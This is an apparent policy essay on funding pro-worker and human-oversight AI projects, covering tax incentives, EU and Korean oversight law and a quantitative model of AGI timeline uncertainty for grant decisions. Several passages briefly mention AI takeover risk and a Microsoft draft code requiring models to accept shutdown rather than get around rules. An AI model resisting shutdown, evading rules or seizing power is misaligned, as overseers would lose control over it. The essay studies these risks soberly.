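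Public and charitable projects have fewer options. Taylor and colleagues complained in August 2025 that governments and funders had to choose between expensive national computing infrastructure and a scattered set of "AI for good" applications, many of which had no clear problem to solve. They would prefer the money to go to small language models that communities own and train on their own data. They also think these models are cheap to build. If so, something other than cost must explain the lack of investment.

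### The Turing Trap

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people couldn't tell its conversation from a person's. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that this goal of imitating people has had bad economic effects. A machine that does exactly what a worker does can replace that worker, who then loses the power to bargain for a share of the profits. Workers are still needed when a machine does something people can't do, and such a machine may also create products nobody could make before.

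Brynjolfsson thinks that engineers, executives and governments all have more incentive to automate than is good for society. He thinks removing the excess incentive would be enough, and he doesn't want to slow technology down.

The economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors explain how such an excess could arise. In their view, the direction of technology isn't fixed. Researchers work on whatever pays, and a firm that is good at making one kind of product finds it easier to make more of the same. AI companies that have learned to sell automation will tend to keep selling it, and start-ups that hope to sell to those companies, or be bought by them, will follow.

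Employers can also gain from automation that makes the economy poorer. Suppose a technician earns $60,000 because the firm depends on their specialised knowledge, but could earn only $40,000 elsewhere. A machine that does the same work for $55,000 saves the firm $5,000. But the economy uses $55,000 of resources to free a worker whose time is worth $40,000 in another job, so it loses $15,000.

Acemoglu and colleagues add that managers who expect AGI within a few years have little reason to invest in tools for workers who may soon be unnecessary. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AGI is close. If they are right, forecasts of imminent AGI are discouraging companies from building tools that would have paid off, and a foundation could fill the gap. If the forecasts are right, companies are sensible not to build these tools.

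### How a tax difference can tip the decision

A 2020 paper by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that American taxes added at least 25% to the cost of labour but only about 5% to the cost of equipment and software. Suppose an insurer can process the same claims, equally well, in two ways:

- **With a team:** $60,000 of labour and $30,000 of AI, or $90,000 before tax.
- **With AI alone:** $100,000 of AI.

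The team uses $10,000 less of society's resources than AI alone. But after tax, the team costs the insurer $106,500 ($75,000 for labour and $31,500 for AI), while AI alone costs $105,000, so the insurer automates to save $1,500. If labour and AI were both taxed at 15%, the team would cost $103,500 and AI alone $115,000, and the insurer would keep the team.

A grant could also change the decision. If publicly funded research made the team's AI 5% cheaper, the insurer would keep the team even under the existing taxes. But the tax matters only when the two options cost nearly the same. If AI alone cost $60,000, the insurer would automate under any plausible tax, and society would be better off, at least if the displaced workers found other jobs.

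Falling AI prices limit the effect further. In this example, using AI alone becomes the cheaper choice for society too once those prices have fallen by about 14%. That takes less than three months if prices halve every year, and about a year and a half if they fall by 10% a year. The tax argument is therefore a better reason to act if AI improves slowly than if AGI is two years away.

### What the three economists propose

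Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill more valuable, which is a stricter test than keeping a person involved. One of the three tools they imagine for aircraft mechanics gives instructions so exact that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow them. It keeps a person at work but makes the mechanic's training worthless. Another suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who decides what to do.

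Their real examples include a delivery app in China. Couriers there have to phone customers to get into buildings, so those with impaired hearing got worse reviews. In 2024 the company added a tool that turned speech into text and text into speech. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers then did better than the others, in line with their greater experience. The company built the tool itself, so the example shows that a market can supply pro-worker AI.

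The paper lists nine policies, including equal taxes on labour and machines, research grants, stronger competition law and protection for workers whose expertise companies use to train AI. In July, Acemoglu repeated the case for redirecting AI in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026).

Public purchasing is the policy with the most money behind it. American government programmes paid for $2.1 trillion of health care in 2023, so they could set goals for AI that supports nurses and doctors and pay for care that uses it. A 2009 law did something similar for electronic health records, and within ten years the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly 100%. But a subsidy can spread a product without making it good, and doctors have complained ever since about the time the records take.

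### The case for leaving it to the market

AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that officials can't predict which technologies will help workers. Cash machines, which seemed likely to eliminate bank tellers, made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and gave tellers other work. A government that tried to protect tellers in 1980 might have prevented the change that kept them employed. Teller numbers did fall later, as customers moved to banking on their phones.

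The economist Joshua Gans objects to the definition and, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, doubts that anyone knows what the term means. Skills are valuable partly because they are scarce, so a tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work helps nurses and reduces the doctor's advantage. Mass education likewise reduced the advantage of the few who could already read. This is a serious problem for a policy that aims to raise the value of expertise. It matters less to a funder who wants people to keep making decisions, because that aim is met whether a nurse or a doctor decides.

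*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) makes a related complaint that Brynjolfsson's distinction between automating work and augmenting people is vague and barely tested. Amazon is a standard example of augmentation because it offered readers something no bookshop could. But it also took business from bookshops, whose staff could reasonably say it replaced them.

ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) rejects the whole aim, arguing that wages rise through technology that does more with fewer workers. History supports this over the long run, but the argument assumes that displaced workers have other jobs to go to. If AGI could do those jobs too, past experience would be a poor guide.

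The best evidence that markets would build these systems without special funding is what AI companies already sell. At OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Customers have the same problem, so they will pay for products that make supervision easier. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their view that companies neglect such products as an informal assessment.

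Companies pay for human involvement because the AI still makes mistakes. Once the AI no longer needs help, the customer has no commercial reason to keep the person, and OpenAI is working to reduce how much help its systems need. A firm will rarely pay to preserve somebody's authority over a decision if a cheaper system makes the decision equally well.

Markets also neglect tools whose users aren't customers. Thousands of residents may benefit from a good consultation, but none of them would buy the software, and the council that would have to buy it may not want to hear their views. Research has a similar problem. If a hospital pays for a large trial of ways to help doctors notice AI's errors, every other hospital can use the result for free. Teams of people and AI often do worse than AI alone, so such trials would be useful, but few companies that sell AI to hospitals would want to publish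 a bad result.

### When the law requires a person

Rules can create a market for these systems even where customers don't demand them. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loans. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its output, notice when something is wrong, override the output and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

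The Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A company that had designed oversight software for the original date had to plan for at least 16 months without the customers it expected. December 2027 is also about when the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace a company's researchers.

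South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI in areas including health care and lending. But the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). A large company could pay that more easily than it could redesign a product.

A legal duty creates demand for oversight, but not necessarily for good oversight. Suppose a bank has people review all 10,000 of its automated loan decisions each month. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 830 hours, or five to six full-time jobs, compared with 56 hours at 20 seconds each. If an inspector only checks that somebody clicked "approve", the bank will choose the 20-second reviews.

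Mitchell and colleagues find that official guidance describes what overseers must be able to do but contains little about whether they can realistically do it for each decision. They also find that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who lack the tools for it. A funder could pay for tests in which researchers plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. Regulators could then require systems to pass such a test, which would give companies a reason to compete on it.

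Companies can also set rules for themselves. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

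If Microsoft keeps to the code, it will need reliable ways to interrupt a model and to test whether the model obeys, and it can afford both. Grants for the same work would add most if they made the methods public, so that smaller developers could use them and outsiders could check Microsoft's results. The code also leaves a gap in the workplace, because an agent that always accepts shutdown could still do a whole job without asking anyone for a decision.

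## How should uncertainty about the date change what a funder pays for?

Suppose a foundation has found a useful project that no company would build. AGI might arrive before the project is finished and make it pointless, so the foundation has to decide whether to start now, wait, or pay for something quicker. A simple model only partly supports the common view that a high chance of AGI soon is a reason to hurry.

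### A model of one project

Let *T* be the number of years until AGI arrives and *L* the project's lead time, both counted from January 2027. The project can bring two kinds of benefit.

The first is a one-off benefit, *B*, which the foundation gets only if the project is ready before AGI. An off-switch that companies must install before they build a dangerous system has this kind of benefit, as does a public consultation on whether to allow such a system. The second is a yearly benefit, *b*, such as the time a tool saves a city council's staff. After AGI arrives, the yearly benefit becomes *r* × *b*. If *r* is 0, AGI makes the tool useless. If *r* is 1, the tool stays as useful as before, and if *r* is above 1, it becomes more useful.

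expected value = *B* × P(*T* > *L*) + *b* × (expected years of use before AGI) + *r* × *b* × (expected years of use after AGI)

If the foundation waits a year, the project takes until *L* + 1, and the one-off part falls to *B* × P(*T* > *L* + 1). Waiting therefore costs

*B* × P(*L* < *T* ≤ *L* + 1)

This is *B* times the chance that AGI arrives in the year just after the project would have been ready. If AGI arrives earlier, the project would have been too late even without the delay. If it arrives later, the project is ready in time despite the delay. A high chance of AGI in 2030 is therefore a reason to hurry a three-year project, but a high chance in 2027 is not.

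### Projects of one, three and ten years

To show how much the date matters, the model compares a slow and a fast curve for the probability of AGI, based on two very different forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implies a roughly 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039, which the slow curve spreads evenly at about 1.5 percentage points a year. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. The fast curve starts from the midpoint, 50%, then adds 15 points in 2028, 10 in 2029, 5 in 2030 and 1 in each later year. The additions from 2028 onward are invented for illustration, and the model ignores that the two forecasts define AGI differently.

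| Lead time | Fast curve: ready in time | Points lost by waiting a year | Slow curve: ready in time | Points lost by waiting a year | Half weight on each: ready in time | Points lost by waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 15 | 98% | 1.5 | 74% | 8 |
| 3 years | 25% | 5 | 95% | 1.5 | 60% | 3 |
| 10 years | 14% | 1 | 85% | 1.5 | 49% | 1 |

On the fast curve, the ten-year project is the least likely to be ready in time and the least urgent. Delaying it by a year hardly matters, because AGI will probably arrive long before it is finished. The one-year project is the most urgent, because it would be ready just before a year with a high chance of AGI. On the slow curve, no project is urgent.

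Giving each curve half the weight is a judgment call. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares forecasts from five groups and concludes that none is especially reliable, which is a good reason not to put all the weight on either curve.

To be worth as much as a one-year project, a three-year project needs to produce a larger one-off benefit. The table shows that the benefit needs to be only about 1.2 times as large with half weight on each curve, but twice as large on the fast curve alone.

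Speeding up a project can matter more than starting it promptly. On the fast curve, starting the three-year project a year late loses 5 points, but finishing it in two years instead of three gains 10. A foundation that thinks the fast curve is more likely should therefore find out what extra staff would cost before considering whether the project can wait.

The philosopher Toby Ord does a similar calculation for writing a book in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to having real influence. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, will arrive within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses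 that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first, because the best option is often several times better than the next one.

Ord wrote this in March 2026, before the November forecasts. A five-year project has a 92% chance of being ready in time on the slow curve, 19% on the fast curve and 56% if the two are weighted equally. With a 56% chance, the project would have to be about 1.8 times as valuable as one that delivered its benefits immediately to be equally worth funding. Many projects could meet that threshold, but fewer than on Ord's numbers.

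### What if the project stays useful after AGI?

Uncertainty about the date affects the yearly benefit differently from the one-off benefit. Suppose a three-year project is ready in January 2030 and people use it until the end of 2039. With half weight on each curve, about 5.2 of those ten years fall before AGI and 4.8 after it. The table gives the project's expected value, measured in years of its ordinary benefit.

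| Usefulness after AGI (*r*) | Fast curve | Slow curve | Half weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 11.2 | 14.8 |

If *r* is 1, the date of AGI has no effect on this part of the value. A method for residents to decide what they want from their city's transport might have an *r* close to 1. A course for radiologists whose work AI takes over would have an *r* near 0. Projects meant to keep people in authority after AGI are the most likely to have an *r* above 1, in which case earlier AGI makes them more valuable.

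A foundation can often do more about *r* than about its forecast. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.5 adds 2.4 years' worth of benefit. A change in the forecast would add as much only if the weight on the fast curve fell from 50% to 16%. It may therefore be worth paying developers to make a consultation tool work with any AI model, so that it doesn't depend on the weaknesses of the current one.

A project that would be useful after AGI may not be useful if it is finished after AGI. The table assumes that somebody completes the project even if AGI arrives in 2027, and that it is then as useful as if it had been there all along. That might be true of a library of public records, but it would be false of an off-switch that a company had to build into its system from the start. The value of such an off-switch belongs in *B*.

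A foundation also has an ordinary reason not to wait, because delay loses some of the yearly benefit. If a tool would save a hospital $1 million a year, delaying it by a year loses about $1 million when AGI is far away. The prospect of AGI reduces that loss if *r* is below 1, because the tool may already be obsolete in the year the hospital misses.

### What would a two-year slowdown change?

If governments or companies delayed AGI by two years, every date on both curves would move two years later. A three-year project would then be as likely to be ready in time as a one-year project is now. On the fast curve, its chance would rise from 25% to 50%, and waiting a year to start would lower that chance by 15 points instead of 5. The one-year project would no longer be urgent, because AGI couldn't arrive before 2029.

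A slowdown can make a project more urgent by giving it a chance it didn't have before. Campaigners who win a two-year delay would have good reason to immediately ask funders to support three-year projects.

A foundation shouldn't count on such a delay, though, because the Swift Centre's forecasters gave only a 19% chance of a deliberate slowdown of a year or more. Even if every such slowdown lasted two years, the three-year project's chance on the fast curve would rise only from 25% to about 30%.

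Which projects gain time from a pause also depends on when it comes. Bostrom (2026) argues that under many assumptions the best course would be to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A pause at that stage would give a court more time to prepare for cases about AI decisions, but it would come too late to help a project that had to influence how companies built the AI.

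### Do early dates deserve extra weight?

So far, the model weights each possible date by its probability. But a project might do much more or much less good if AGI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2045. People who write about AI safety call this difference leverage, and they disagree about which dates have more leverage.

In favour of planning for early dates, Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that few people will have had time to prepare if AGI comes soon, so each contribution matters more. The world of 2028 is also easier to predict than that of 2045. Someone who wrongly plans for an early date has time to change plans, while someone who wrongly plans for a late date may not. On the other side, some work can't be rushed. International agreements may need many steps in sequence, and a movement that grows by a fixed percentage each year achieves most of its growth at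 the end.

Delaney finds the reasons for early dates slightly stronger and suggests planning around the 30th-percentile date. With half weight on each curve, that date is mid-2028 and the median is mid-2036. A three-year project has a 60% chance of being ready in time, but it would look worthless to a foundation planning for 2028 and safe to one planning for 2036. Delaney admits that the 30th-percentile rule is very simplistic and that in theory one should weigh all the dates.

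*Timelines to what? A proposal* does this with explicit weights. It gives the effectiveness of work on AI risks a weight of 3 if AGI arrives before 2029, 1 if it arrives between 2029 and 2036, and 1/3 if it arrives later. These weights come from a survey that asked a slightly different question and, according to the post, may be completely wrong. Applied to the half-and-half forecast, they raise the value the three-year project would need from 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the one-year project.

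The extra weight on 2027 does not affect that result, since none of the three projects could be ready before 2028. A funder who thinks 2027 matters most would need to fund something that works within months, such as staff to help a legislature with a bill it is already considering.

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor reach a different conclusion in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they call a rough research note. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. They separate the aim of stopping AI from taking over from that of making the future better if it doesn't, for example by preventing a few people from using AI to seize power.

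For the first aim, MacAskill and Taylor think leverage is highest if AI research is automated within two to ten years. People who already know the field should concentrate on the early part of that range, because they can start at once. Funders should concentrate on the later part, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year, with no time to train researchers or set up organisations. For the second aim, they think leverage is highest if automation is more than ten years away, partly because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from the improvements.

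Most human-centred projects serve the second aim. If MacAskill and Taylor are right, a foundation that pays for better courts or public consultations should give late dates extra weight. If we reverse the weights in the previous example, so that late dates count three times as much and early dates a third as much, the three-year project is worth nearly as much as the one-year project even when their benefits are equal.

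Their argument depends on some uncertain judgements. They estimate that a future without AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because power would be less likely to end up with very few people. They also expect such a future to be less valuable if automation comes in 2045 rather than 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence. A different view of China's prospects could reverse part of the result.

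A foundation probably shouldn't use a factor of three in either direction unless it has a reason specific to the project, as it does for a consultation on pausing AI.

### When is it better to wait?

Waiting lets a foundation learn which curve is closer to the truth. Suppose it gives each curve half weight and 2027 passes without AGI. That outcome had a 50% chance on the fast curve and a 98% chance on the slow one, so the foundation should lower the fast curve's weight to about a third. A three-year project started in January 2028 would then have a 77% chance of being ready in time.

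Waiting lowers the chance from 60%, for a project started in 2027, to 57%, because the 77% applies only if AGI doesn't arrive in 2027. On these numbers, there is a 26% chance that AGI does arrive that year, in which case waiting saves the foundation the money it would have wasted.

If the whole grant is paid at the start and costs *C*, starting now is better when

3.3% × *B* > 26% × *C*

so *B* has to be about eight times *C*. For the one-year project, the figure is about three times, and for the ten-year project, about twenty. These thresholds leave out the yearly benefit, which would lower them.

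They also assume that saved money will be as useful to the foundation after AGI as it is now. If AGI made money a tenth as useful, the three-year project's threshold would fall from eight to 0.8, and almost anything worth funding would be worth starting now. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* values leftover money by its logarithm, so each extra dollar adds less than the last. But money could also become more useful shortly before or after AGI, because a funder might be able to hire thousands of AI researchers. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and the decision whether to wait depends heavily on the answer.

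Paying in instalments gets some of the benefit of waiting without the delay. If the foundation pays a third of the grant each year and stops if AGI makes the project useless, the threshold for the three-year project falls from eight times its cost to four times. The contract could also let the foundation change the project's aims halfway through, for instance from helping doctors diagnose patients to helping patients challenge an AI's diagnosis.

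Ord, by contrast, warns against waiting for the uncertainty to disappear, because it probably won't until AGI is almost here, when only the crudest responses would be left. Sarma and colleagues add that starting and stopping research whenever forecasts shift is expensive, since research programmes take years to mature. They recommend that funders decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as an AI completing weeks-long software projects without help, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against making the response automatic, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without causing much change in policy.

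More information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose a three-year project has a one-off benefit 1.5 times that of a one-year project. The three-year project is the better choice unless the foundation gives the fast curve more than about 78% of the weight. A study that might raise that weight from 50% to 60% wouldn't change which project the foundation should fund.

### Would the money do more good in AI safety?

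The best-known model of when to spend money on AI safety comes from Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). It assumes that one funder controls all the money meant for AI safety. Each year, the funder can pay for research, buy influence over AI developers, or invest the money for later. Research and influence both lose value over time. Together they determine the chance that AGI goes well, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they increase. The model searches for the spending plan that gives the best chance, averaged over the possible dates of AGI.

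Using best-guess inputs, the model recommended that funders spend at least 5% of their capital a year, when the actual rate was at most 3%. The right rate depended on both the date of AGI and the difficulty of making it safe. If safety was hard, the model recommended spending about 35% a year for a median date of 2030 but only about 5% for 2050, because with the later date a funder could save until it had enough money to make a real difference. A foundation that started with $100 million and earned no investment income would have $27 million left after three years of spending 35% a year, or $86 million if it spent 5%.

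The result also depends on whether there is a "fire alarm", a sign to funders that AGI is about to arrive. Being able to spend 10% of the money in the last six months raised the model's measure of success by 36%. With an alarm, the model's recommended spending in the early years was also higher. Real funders may not get such a clear signal, since people already disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

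The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook gave some of them only five minutes' thought. It leaves out research that other people would pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, and it assumes that spending can't affect when AGI arrives. It also measures only whether AGI goes well, so it can't compare AI safety with better hospitals or councils.

In the simple model of one project, a safety project and a human-centred project with the same lead time and only one-off benefits are equally likely to be ready before AGI. An early date then reduces the value of both by the same proportion, so the foundation should choose whichever has the larger benefit. Early AGI favours safety work only if the safety project is quicker or its benefit is larger when AGI arrives early.

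Suppose a safety project takes one year and is worth 100 points if it is ready before AGI, while a tool takes three years to build and is worth 10 points for each year of use until the end of 2039. With half weight on each curve, the safety project has an expected value of 74. The tool's expected value is 52 if AGI makes it useless and 76 if it stays half as useful. These values are invented to make the choice close. Many people who worry about AGI would value the safety project at thousands of points, and then no plausible value of *r* would make the tool the better choice.

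Two of Cook and Corlouer's guesses make the comparison less one-sided. They assume safety research loses about 3% of its value a year, and influence loses half its value in under three years. If AGI arrived 22 years after the grant, about half of the research's value would remain, but less than 1% of the influence's. Paying for access to today's AI companies is therefore a poor way to prepare for AGI in 2050, while a useful tool would have helped people in the meantime.

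The other guess is about how crowded each field is. In their model, doubling yearly research spending produces only about 1.23 times as much new research. If safety already received ten times as much money as an equally promising human-centred field, and returns diminished in the same way in both, the next dollar for safety would achieve about a fifth as much as the next dollar for the other field. A foundation should then still prefer safety if it thinks AI safety matters ten times as much, but not if it thinks safety matters only three times as much.

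### Quick tools, long research, both or neither

A foundation should pay for quick tools if it gives most weight to the fast curve and the benefit has to come before AGI. A one-year trial of ways to catch an AI agent's errors would qualify, provided companies or regulators were ready to use the results in early 2028. If those companies or regulators would need another two years to act, the trial is a three-year project and has half the chance of success on the fast curve.

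Long research makes sense if its results could stay useful after AGI, or if they could be so much more valuable than a quick tool's that they justify a lower chance of being ready in time. With half weight on each curve, a ten-year project needs a one-off benefit about 1.5 times as large as a one-year project's, which is a low bar for research that could start a new field. But the results also have to suit a changed world. Forethought's essay on broad timelines advises people who plan for late dates to rely less on the companies and politicians that are powerful today. A ten-year study built around one company's chatbot could become obsolete even if AGI never arrived.

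Funding both programmes is usually better than choosing one, as long as each can use more or less money. If output grows as slowly with spending as Cook and Corlouer assume for safety research, the first dollars in any programme do far more good than the last. For one-year and three-year programmes with equal one-off benefits, a funder who gives the two timeline curves equal weight should put about 57% of the money into the one-year programme and 43% into the three-year one. Even on the fast curve alone, the three-year programme should get 27%. A small foundation may not be able to divide its money like this, because some projects, such as an off-switch, are useless if only half finished. It can instead fill a gap left by other funders. Ord suspects that people who specialise in AI risk are already betting heavily on early dates, while governments are doing too little about them, so the gap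 may differ between funders.

A foundation should not fund a tool if a company would build it anyway, or if the next dollar spent on AI safety would clearly do more good. It should also turn down a five-year project that would have no use after AGI if the only reason to fund it is that AGI might come in 2028, because the project would not be finished by then.
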